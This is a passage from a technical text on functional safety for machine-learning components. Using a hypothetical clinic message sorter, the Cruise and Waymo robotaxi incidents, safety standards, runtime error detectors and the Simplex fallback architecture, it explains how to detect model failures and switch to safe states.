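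The last row is easy to overlook because each of those labels looks cautious on its own. Software can detect a missing or late label with a simple timer, but a timer can't detect a wrong label, which looks like any other.

### A safe state for each operating condition

When the model cannot be relied on, the sorter's safe state is to put every message in the nurse queue marked "unsorted" and alert staff. Sending everything to the urgent queue instead would make the urgent messages hard to find, and sending everything to the routine queue would make urgent messages look harmless. Holding messages until the model returns would add the length of the outage to every patient's wait.

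The programmers can make the nurse queue the default, much as gravity pulls down a semaphore arm. They can place each message there as soon as it arrives, marked unsorted, and let only a valid label move it. If the supplier or the network then fails, new messages are already in the right place. The nurses still need the alert so they know more messages are coming. This design doesn't protect against a wrong label, which moves a message just as a correct one does.

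One safe state does not suit every condition:

| Condition | Safe state |
|---|---|
| Open, with nurses on duty | Messages enter the nurse queue marked unsorted, and staff receive an alert |
| Open, but the nurses cannot keep up | As above, and the online form asks new patients to telephone |
| Closed for the night | The form accepts no messages and shows the out-of-hours number |
| The inbox software has failed | The form closes, and staff work from a separate list of messages already received |
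| The model has been mislabelling messages for some time | Every unopened message since the last successful check returns to the nurse queue, marked unsorted |

A safe state has to cover work the system has already done, as the mislabelling case shows. If staff discover at noon that the labels have been wrong since ten, switching to the nurses protects only patients who write after noon, but up to 200 earlier messages may still be in the wrong queues.

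The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 adds a condition from control engineering that the switch must happen while the system can still reach the safe state. For example, a car needs time to stop, and a nurse queue that already holds 300 messages can no longer safely take another.

IEC 61508 also ranks the ways of reducing risk, with inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. Filing messages with the nurses on arrival is a design measure, an alarm is a protective device, and a notice telling patients with chest pain to call an ambulance is information. Urgent requests kept reaching English GPs online despite clear instructions, which supports putting information last.

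### The Cruise crash: the wrong safe state

Engineers of self-driving cars call their safe state a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that a car reaches when it cannot or should not finish its trip. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, decided how a car should reach this state based on the fault. A car with a minor fault finished its shift, while a car with a more serious one pulled over at the roadside. A car that had lost its main driving system stopped quickly in its lane.

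Cruise's software also had to choose a response after a collision, and on 2 October 2023 it chose the wrong one. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits a pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
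| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It comes to a first stop, then pulls forward at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) beyond its first stop |

Exponent judged that a human driver would probably not have avoided the impact, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it began moving the car out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop, which would have kept the car still. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not treat that position as a stopping place because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map.

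The car had not been in a degraded state before the crash, so no fault alarm prompted a more cautious response. Its left-hand camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. About four seconds after its first stop, the car began to stop again because of a much cruder signal, one wheel turning differently from the others. It came to rest three seconds later.

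Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driverless software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. According to the report, pulling over is still the intended response in many collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

The difficulty is that the software had to choose between two safe states using information that the crash itself had made unreliable. A simple calculation shows what the default should be. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car, *D* the harm from dragging that person, and *B* the harm from blocking the lane when nobody is there. Pulling over does less harm on average only if *pD* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which means:

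*p* < *B* / (*B* + *D*)

If dragging someone is 100 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should pull over only when the probability of dragging someone is below about 1%. After the car has hit a pedestrian whom the software can no longer locate, an estimate that low is hardly justified. On a level crossing, the harm from staying put (*B*) is much larger, so moving may be right even at a higher probability.

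### The Waymo stoppages: many safe states at once

Stopping to request help is a reasonable response when a single car cannot work out how to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many of the company's robotaxis stopped to request help at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and that the outage knocked out mobile networks.

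Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for a confirmation check before crossing. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to a company statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

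Even a well-staffed support centre can be overloaded when many cars need help for the same reason. Suppose a centre serves 1,000 cars, each of which needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average ten cars are waiting at any moment, and a centre that can help 20 at once is overloaded less than 0.2% of the time. But if a power cut makes a tenth of the cars request help at once, the centre receives 100 requests. Its planners estimated average demand correctly, but they assumed that the cars would need help independently.

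SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator of three events during the stoppages in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the Fire Department's response. It warned that the city's records were incomplete, so there may have been more. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many requests at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

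As the blackout went on, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). This amounted to a separate safe state for the fleet. Waymo also announced better emergency procedures and software that would let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the software reduces requests for human checks, fewer cars will block the road, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions to cross.

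The health service faces the same problem if its supplier's model fails, because every other customer loses the model at the same time. A practice can plan to borrow nurses from a neighbouring practice during a local fault, but when the supplier's model fails, a neighbour that uses the same model will need its own nurses.

### Setting the time to harm

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, gives the time to harm a formal place in the design. Its fault tolerant time interval ends at the hazardous event, which comes before any injury. Engineers have to satisfy:

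detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

The standard does not give a table of values, so engineers work out the interval for each hazard. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a steering fault may leave only a fraction of a second to respond.

For the message sorter, the clinicians specified that no message should wait more than 30 minutes for a first look. In the worst case, an urgent message arrives just as the model fails, so the interval is also 30 minutes. The service cannot assume that a failure will happen during a quiet period, because at the rate Basu and colleagues found, a hazardous message would arrive about every seven minutes. The 30 minutes must cover noticing the fault, switching to the nurses, and waiting until a nurse is free.

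A wrong label may go unnoticed. The service can therefore add an *unread-message alarm*, a conventional program that alerts staff to any message nobody has opened 20 minutes after it arrived, whatever its label. Staff then have ten minutes to open it. This means someone must look briefly at every message within the half hour. At a minute each, 100 messages an hour would occupy nearly two nurses.

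### Setting the tolerable failure rate

A safety function, such as the unread-message alarm, is intended to reach or keep a safe state for a specific hazardous event. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a band of tolerable failure rates. How the failure rate is measured depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure each time | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
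|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the health service will tolerate one dangerous failure of its alarm in 100 years. If 1,000 clinics buy the same product, that rate still means an average of ten failures a year between them. A service open ten hours a day for 250 days a year runs for 250,000 hours in a century. One failure in that time is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in the SIL 1 band.

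The middle column would give the wrong answer because it is only for functions that rarely have to act. If a message overruns its 20 minutes once a week, the alarm has to act about 5,000 times in the century, and one failure in 5,000 falls in that column's SIL 3 band. But with weekly use, a message will overrun soon after the alarm breaks, so the target should be based on how often the alarm breaks.

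Engineers calculate these rates mainly from random hardware failures. For software faults, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels. ISO 26262 has its own scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, based on how severe an injury could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how well people could control it.

Nobody is likely to certify an inbox to IEC 61508, which is mainly for industrial equipment, but the standard's failure limits still help to decide what the service can rely on. GPT-5.5 missed about two-thirds of the hazards in Basu and colleagues' study. At that rate the sorter would miss five or six hazardous messages an hour, while SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Most of those misses might hurt nobody, and newer models may do better, but such a large gap is a strong reason not to make the model the safety function.

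### AI inside and outside the safety function

TR 5469 separates AI that performs a safety function from AI whose equipment a conventional safety function protects. It does this with *usage levels*, which fit different designs of the message sorter as follows:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the health service |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The label alone decides which messages get a look within 30 minutes |
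| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for signs of trouble in the alarm and reports them to a technician |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | A model helps programmers write the alarm's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The label sets the order of first looks, and the alarm enforces the limit |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | Nurses take first looks in order of arrival, and the label cannot change that order |

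The example for level C is based on one in the report, in which an AI technique changes how often a safety system has to act. A poor sorter would set off the unread-message alarm more often, though it could not switch the alarm off.

TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk enough for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. Parts of one model can be in different classes, since engineers can use existing methods to review the ordinary program code beneath a neural network.

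The model's class does not matter at level D, because existing standards are enough for the separate safety function. At every other level, a Class III model has no accepted route. If the hosted language model is in Class III, moving it from A1 to C reduces how much depends on it but does not solve the problem of evidence. Only moving it to level D solves that problem, but this loses some of the benefit of sorting, because an urgent message is first read no sooner than a routine one. TR 5469 also allows learning during use only at level D.

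The report favours designing the system to tolerate failures over improving the AI alone. It describes three arrangements, any one of which may be enough: a simpler backup without AI, a supervisor that keeps the AI within safe limits, and several models whose outputs are combined. A supervisor can be too strict. If the unread-message alarm went off after two minutes, the nurses would have to read every message as it arrived, and the sorter would serve no purpose.

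### New standards and the rules for machinery

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. Its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. DIN says Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, and lists its project as started in February 2025. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

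ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain worked examples. Its catalogue entry shows that voting and comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The text can still change at that stage, so a supplier cannot yet use it as a settled basis for a safety claim. BSI says the drafting group includes both AI and functional safety specialists, working jointly.

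Road vehicles already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing has malfunctioned. The Cruise crash is closer to the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds a method for deriving safety requirements for AI, a safety life cycle that continues after the vehicle is on the road, and guidance on data. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers instead build an *assurance argument*, a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough.

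Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to AI in machinery such as presses and industrial robots, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect those in the AI Act, give a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028.

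For a camera system that stops a press when a hand comes near, the manufacturer's robustness duty will eventually come from machinery law, with much the same content as Article 15 of the AI Act. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity, so the delayed European robustness standard matters to machine builders too.

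### Can a learned component have a failure-rate target?

The unread-message alarm can have a target failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but there is disagreement about whether the model itself could have such a target.

Failure targets are useful because it is hard to judge whether a risk is tolerable without knowing how often the system fails. TR 5469 mentions several criteria for accepting risk, including GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good". To apply it, the health service would have to measure how often its nurses missed urgent messages before the model arrived and compare the model's rate with theirs, rather than rely on people's impressions of the model.

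The case against concerns what testing can prove. For a system with AI, TR 5469 accepts that testing gives no hard upper bound on the error rate. It gives a confidence interval, and only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in use. Even then, low rates need very large tests. If a model misses a fraction *p* of urgent messages, the probability that it gets through *n* independent ones without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of faultless tests needed for 95% confidence:

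*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

To show that the model misses fewer than one urgent message in 1,000, it would have to handle about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss. At 82 hazardous messages a day, clinicians would need more than seven working weeks to collect them and would have to identify every one correctly. To show a rate below 4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour by testing alone, the service would have to run for 750,000 hours without a failure, which is 300 years of opening hours.

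The robotaxi cases show how little a large total can prove. Even if Waymo's cars had handled 7,000 dark signals without an error or human confirmation, that would support only the claim that they fail less than about once in 2,300 signals. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the crash without injuring a pedestrian. That record supported a pedestrian injury rate below roughly one per 1.7 million miles, but it was no evidence of how the software would respond to a person under the car.

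TR 5469 suggests testing dangerous but rare situations more often than they occur in practice. This finds weaknesses sooner, but the failure rate in the test is then no longer the rate in use. To recover that rate, engineers have to weight each type of situation *i* by how often it really occurs:

P(failure) = Σ P(situation *i*) × P(failure in situation *i*)

Developers can measure how often the model fails when a patient describes a heart attack as indigestion, but they may have only a rough guess at how often patients do that. Their estimate of the overall failure rate also leaves out any situation nobody has thought of.

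IEC 61508 relies on development methods for conventional software, but those methods depend on a specification that engineers can check the program against. A learned model lacks such a specification, so supporters of targets cannot fully answer the objection by replying that conventional software has the same weakness. ISO/PAS 8800 discusses both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments as parts of the assurance argument.

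For a hosted language model the sceptics have the stronger case, because the count of faultless messages starts again each time the supplier replaces the model. The health service can still measure how many urgent messages the model misses, and record the result with its confidence interval, the model version and the dates of the messages. That figure helps the service decide how many nurses it needs and whether to keep the model. The target of 4 × 10⁻⁶ should apply to the alarm, because engineers can analyse its hardware and program without waiting 300 years.

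## Detecting when the model should no longer be relied on

The sorter can reach its safe state in time only if something detects the failure. A timer is enough to detect a lost connection, but the detectors used to catch wrong labels given with high confidence are less reliable and also raise false alarms.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

A *timeout* raises an alarm if the model has not returned a label within a set time, say 30 seconds, after the sorter sends it a message. A *heartbeat* is a test request that the sorter sends at regular intervals, so that staff learn of an outage even when no patient is writing. Together they catch supplier outages, network faults and software that has hung, but they miss any wrong label that arrives on time.

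The deadline should be longer than the average response time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers design the software and chips that run neural networks for average speed, so individual response times vary widely. A deadline close to the average would trigger alarms for many healthy requests. The health service can wait well beyond its usual response time, because 30 seconds is a small part of the 30 minutes a message may wait.

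A heartbeat can also succeed while the model is down if it reaches only the supplier's front-end server. A better heartbeat sends an invented message with an obvious label, such as one describing crushing chest pain, through the whole sorter. This might also reveal that a technician has overwritten the sorting instructions.

### Rules for inputs and outputs

Input checks compare each case with written limits. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a model that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The check compares the aircraft's position and angles with fixed ranges, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. Engineers can verify and certify explicit rules like these, but only for conditions they can measure. The system's specification also required clear daylight, which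 the check could not confirm because the image data did not record the weather.

The sorter could check each message's language, length and attachments, and leave any message outside the tested limits to the nurses. These checks would catch an empty message or one in an untested language, but they would miss a heart attack that a patient describes in ordinary English as indigestion.

Output checks start with format, because the model must return exactly one of the three labels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing such conditions into an explicit contract that covers permitted outputs, response times and assumptions about the input. If something violates the contract, the component should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of passing on a doubtful answer.

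A *plausibility rule* compares the model's label with other evidence. For example, a message containing "can't breathe" should not be labelled routine. Such rules catch mistakes that someone foresaw, but a rule that looks for "chest pain" misses "an elephant is sitting on my chest" and raises a false alarm at "no chest pain".

Another check is to list the possible labels in a different order and see whether the model still chooses the same one. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that, like the sorter, choose from a fixed list of options. In one test, reordering the options changed a small model's choice about 12% of the time. The check doubles the computation, and it improved error detection only slightly.

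### Confidence thresholds and abstention

Many models can give a probability with each label. A system *abstains* when it declines to use a label because the probability is too low or some other risk score is too high. Abstaining is simple at the health service because every message starts in the nurse queue and can stay there.

If *r*(*x*) is the risk score of message *x* and τ is the threshold, the error rate among the labels the system uses is:

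*R*(τ) = P(label is wrong | *r*(*x*) ≤ τ)

A stricter threshold leaves more messages to the nurses and should lower *R*(τ) if wrong labels tend to have higher risk scores than correct ones.

Having a model abstain when it is uncertain often helps on familiar text. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) compared nine uncertainty measures on a model that classifies sentences as simple or complex. Abstaining on the least certain 10% raised its F1 score from 0.81 to 0.85. On text from other sources and in other languages, the classifier did worse and abstaining helped less. Measures based on distance from the training data sometimes made the results worse. The most reliable measures ran the model 20 times with parts of it randomly switched off. This took about 13 times as long as reading the probabilities from a single run, and a customer cannot do it with a hosted model.

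A customer can send a hosted model the same question several times and see how much the answers differ in meaning, a measure called *semantic entropy*. This measure fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models on three sets of questions, two of them biomedical or medical. With one model, many wrong answers and many correct ones had a semantic entropy of almost zero. With another, thresholds chosen to keep errors below a strict target let through far more errors than intended.

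A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. Adding one usually helped, but it did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets on the medical questions, the hardest of the three sets. Suppliers of hosted models also rarely give the access to model internals that a probe needs.

A supplier may provide probabilities, but according to the 2025 paper *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, researchers have not agreed on how to turn them into abstention scores, and small changes to the examples in a prompt can outweigh the effects under study.

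### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The health service would proceed as follows:

1. Clinicians label *n* past messages that nobody used to build the sorter.
2. For each message, the service calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. It chooses a tolerated miss rate α and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold *q* is the score at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
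4. For each new message, it keeps every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one label remains, the sorter uses it. Otherwise it abstains.

With 999 past messages and α = 10%, the threshold is the 900th score. If that score is 0.7, the service keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A message with probabilities of 0.85 for urgent, 0.10 for nurse and 0.05 for routine goes to the urgent queue. One with 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 keeps two labels, so it stays with the nurses.

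The guarantee is that the correct label will be among those kept at least 90% of the time. This rate, called *coverage*, is averaged over all messages, so it can be high even if the service fails on the hazardous ones. At the rate Basu and colleagues found, 82 of the day's 1,000 messages are hazardous. The service could drop the correct label for all 82 and still reach 91.8% coverage. To prevent this, the service can calibrate a separate threshold on urgent messages.

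Coverage also differs from the error rate among the labels the sorter uses. If 500 of the 1,000 messages keep a single label, all 100 permitted misses could be among them, and a fifth of the labels it uses would be wrong.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning the past messages and the new one would be equally likely in any order. In practice, the new message must be like another draw from the same pool, and the same model must score it in the same way. A new illness or a change at the supplier can break this assumption.

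Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how coverage changes when a model's settings change but the trained model and the questions stay the same. They tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the precision with which the computer stores the model's numbers and the *temperature*, a setting that makes its probabilities sharper or flatter. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with a target of 90%, coverage averaged 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration and 63.9% when they differed. With the worst mismatch for each model, it averaged 50.8%.

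The damage was much smaller on some other datasets, and nobody can yet predict which changes will matter. A user can calibrate under every plausible setting and keep the most lenient threshold. This restored the target in nearly all cases, but it lets more labels pass, so the sorter abstains more often. A customer who cannot see the supplier's settings has to recalibrate whenever the scores change noticeably.

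### Abstention under realistic shift

Saeed and colleagues compared ways of abstaining on data that differed from the calibration data, including new subjects, changed category proportions, requests that no option covered, and altered lists of options. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers used, and tested each model 27 times, across nine settings and three training runs.

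| Rule for abstaining | Model size | Answers used | Errors among them | Tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 0.6 billion parameters | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Highest probability | 0.6 billion | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Learned risk score | 0.6 billion | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction | 4 billion | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Highest probability | 4 billion | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
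| Learned risk score | 4 billion | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

Conformal prediction controls coverage, so it did not guarantee a 10% error rate here. For the other two rules, Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds on separate labelled data and accepted only those whose error rate was below 10% with 90% confidence. The learned score combined the highest probability with other signals, including its margin over the second-highest and the number of options. It did best, but its guarantee also applies only to data like the calibration data.

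When calibrated only on ordinary data with a stricter target of 5% errors, the full method used none of the small model's answers on shifted data and only 1.4% of the larger model's.

The models in these studies had at most about 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading hosted models. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but Phillips and colleagues caution that the pattern of failures may also differ. A health service therefore has to measure abstention on its own messages with its own model.

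### Inputs unlike the training data

An *out-of-distribution detector* measures how far an input is from the training data and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a set limit. For the runway images, Dario and colleagues measured brightness, colour saturation, edges and visual complexity, and flagged images with extreme values. For text, a detector can convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure its distance from the nearest known examples. A customer of a hosted model usually has no access to the training data, so the health service would have to compare new messages with those it used for testing.

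Such a detector can catch a new subject or a new style of writing, but models handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, distance alone was almost useless for finding errors. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong one had the greater distance 54% of the time with the smaller model and 50% of the time, the same as chance, with the larger.

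Detectors can also miss inputs that a person would easily see are unlike the training data. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tests it on photographs of house numbers. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the monitor caught 13.6% of the house numbers, and a more conventional detector caught 4.9%.

Detectors can do better if they are trained to predict errors rather than unfamiliarity. *DRIFT* (2026) describes one that uses the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter language model. In most cases where its developers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, it ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a correct one 75% to 93% of the time. These results are encouraging, but a service cannot set its threshold from a good ranking alone, and customers of a hosted model can rarely read its internal activity.

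### What false alarms cost

Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 messages are outside the model's scope, perhaps because they describe a new drug or belong in none of the three queues. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 49 | about 10 |
| Total alarms | 67 | about 28 |
| Missed messages | 2 | 2 |

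At the 5% rate, only 27% of the alarms are real, even though the detector catches nine out of ten. This is because messages within the model's scope outnumber the others by 49 to 1. If π is the share of messages outside the scope, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes the detector still catches 90% at a stricter threshold. A detector as weak as the conventional one in *TERMon* would catch about one of the 20 messages and raise ten false alarms.

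False alarms take up nurses' time and make some patients wait longer, while missed messages can harm patients' health. Managers see the nurses' workload every day but may not hear about a missed message for weeks, so they may be tempted to set the threshold too high.

If each alarm takes a nurse a minute, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% saves about 39 minutes a day, provided detection stays at 90%. If detection falls to 70%, the service saves about 43 minutes a day but misses four more messages, which is about 11 minutes saved for each extra miss. Few clinicians would accept that trade if the missed messages could be urgent.

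False alarms can be a much bigger problem in other settings. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms whose monitors could stop a task and restart it, and assumed that a restart costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt. Under that assumption, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would cost more than it saved if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

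The false-alarm rate in use can also differ greatly from the one chosen in testing. One monitor, with its threshold set to give 5% false alarms, averaged 26.5% on new tasks. At that rate, the health service would get about 260 false alarms a day.

Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines this risk for a safe text as the probability that the monitor flags it at *any* step while the model is writing. With a 1% risk at each of 20 independent steps, the total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

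### Drift across many messages

Drift statistics compare a run of recent cases with an earlier period, so they can detect changes too small to notice in any single case. One common method, *CUSUM*, adds up small deviations:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is how far message *t* is from normal and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total returns to zero while messages look normal and climbs when many in a row are slightly unusual. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit.

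Another method counts the labels. If 50 messages normally include 5 urgent, 20 nurse and 25 routine, but the latest 50 include 12, 20 and 18, the service can compare the observed counts *O* with the expected counts *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E* = 49/5 + 0 + 49/25 ≈ 11.8

Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 0.3% of windows. Since the service would repeat the test all day, it needs a stricter limit than a single test would.

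Saeed and colleagues tested both methods on streams of 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 that included shifted ones. When all 200 later cases came from a new subject or included requests that no option covered, CUSUM on distance or on their risk score detected the change in at least 97% of streams, after an average of 2 to 13 cases. CUSUM detected almost none of the changes in how common each category was, because each case still looked ordinary. The label count detected 95% of those changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 cases, but it also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% target.

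A drift alarm does not prove that the model has become worse. In these tests, accuracy did not fall when the mix of categories changed. At the health service, a rise in urgent labels could mean that the model is failing or that flu has arrived, so a clinician has to read a sample of messages to tell which. Drift statistics also miss an error that was there from the start, because the comparison period contains the same error.

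### Detecting trouble in time

Even a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. The time condition for cars applies to other systems too, with the reaction time split into deciding and switching:

detection time + decision time + switching time < time to harm

In the robot simulations, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues returned to saved moments in failed attempts and tried either continuing or a scripted recovery. For one robot model, 32 of 66 failures had no saved moment from which either option was likely to work at least half the time. In the other 34, the last such moment was at a median of step 64 of 220. A monitor designed to detect lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Alarms at random times were also usually too late, so part of the problem was that the chance to recover disappeared early.

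The health service has 30 minutes. Suppose the sorter sends a heartbeat every minute, allows 30 seconds for each reply and raises an alarm after three failures in a row. Detection then takes up to 3.5 minutes. If staff need two minutes to decide and five to switch, nearly 20 minutes remain for a nurse to reach the message. The other detectors take different amounts of time at 100 messages an hour:

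| Detector | Typical time to an alarm | Can it stop the first bad label? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 30 seconds | No label arrives, so the message stays with the nurses |
| Format and plausibility rules | Under a second | Yes, if a rule covers the mistake |
| Confidence or distance threshold | Seconds | Yes, if the score crosses the threshold |
| CUSUM, after 2 to 13 messages | 1 to 8 minutes | No |
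| Label count, after 36 messages | 22 minutes | No |

Drift statistics cannot protect a single decision, because they can raise an alarm only after several more messages have arrived. The label count needs 36 messages, which would take 22 minutes to arrive and include about three hazardous ones. At only 20 messages an hour, it would take almost two hours. A drift alarm is still useful, because staff can return unopened messages to the nurse queue and prevent further errors.

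None of these detectors dependably catches a confident wrong label on an ordinary-looking message, so the service has to rely on its unread-message alarm in those cases.

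## Switching from the model to a fallback

Control engineers have worked since the 1990s on how to switch from an untrusted controller to a trusted fallback. Many of their runtime assurance designs derive from the *Simplex architecture*.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has three parts: a capable controller that engineers do not fully trust, a simple controller whose behaviour they have verified, and a monitor that decides which of the two acts. At every check, the sequence is:

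1. The capable controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state in which that action would leave the system by the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Nesti and colleagues recount that engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It suits AI models because the simple controller does not have to do the same job as the capable one. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking and hovering as examples of what the simple controller might do. A drone's model can choose a landing site even if its fallback can only hover, provided the battery lasts until someone solves the problem.

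The states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe make up the *recoverable set*, *R*. If the monitor checks every *T* seconds, it allows an action at time *t* only if:

*x*(*s*) ∈ *R* for every *s* from *t* to *t* + *T*

Here *x*(*s*) is the state of the system at time *s*. Being in *R* now is not enough, because the system could leave *R* before the next check.

### A braking example

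Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback is to brake. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. The stopping distance is:

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 m

If the monitor switches to the fallback when the obstacle is 25 metres away, the car still hits it at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h), even though the brakes work as designed. The recoverable set consists of the combinations of speed and distance that leave enough room to stop.

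The monitor also has to allow for the time between checks. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the model can accelerate the car by up to 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 m/s, and from that speed it needs 28 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to block full acceleration when the obstacle is less than 29.5 metres away.

On a wet road, a car travelling at 15 m/s might brake at only 3 m/s² and need 42 metres to stop. If engineers always assume a wet road, the car will brake needlessly early on dry days. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by calculating recoverable sets in advance for many conditions. At runtime, the monitor uses only the sets for conditions that could apply during the recovery.

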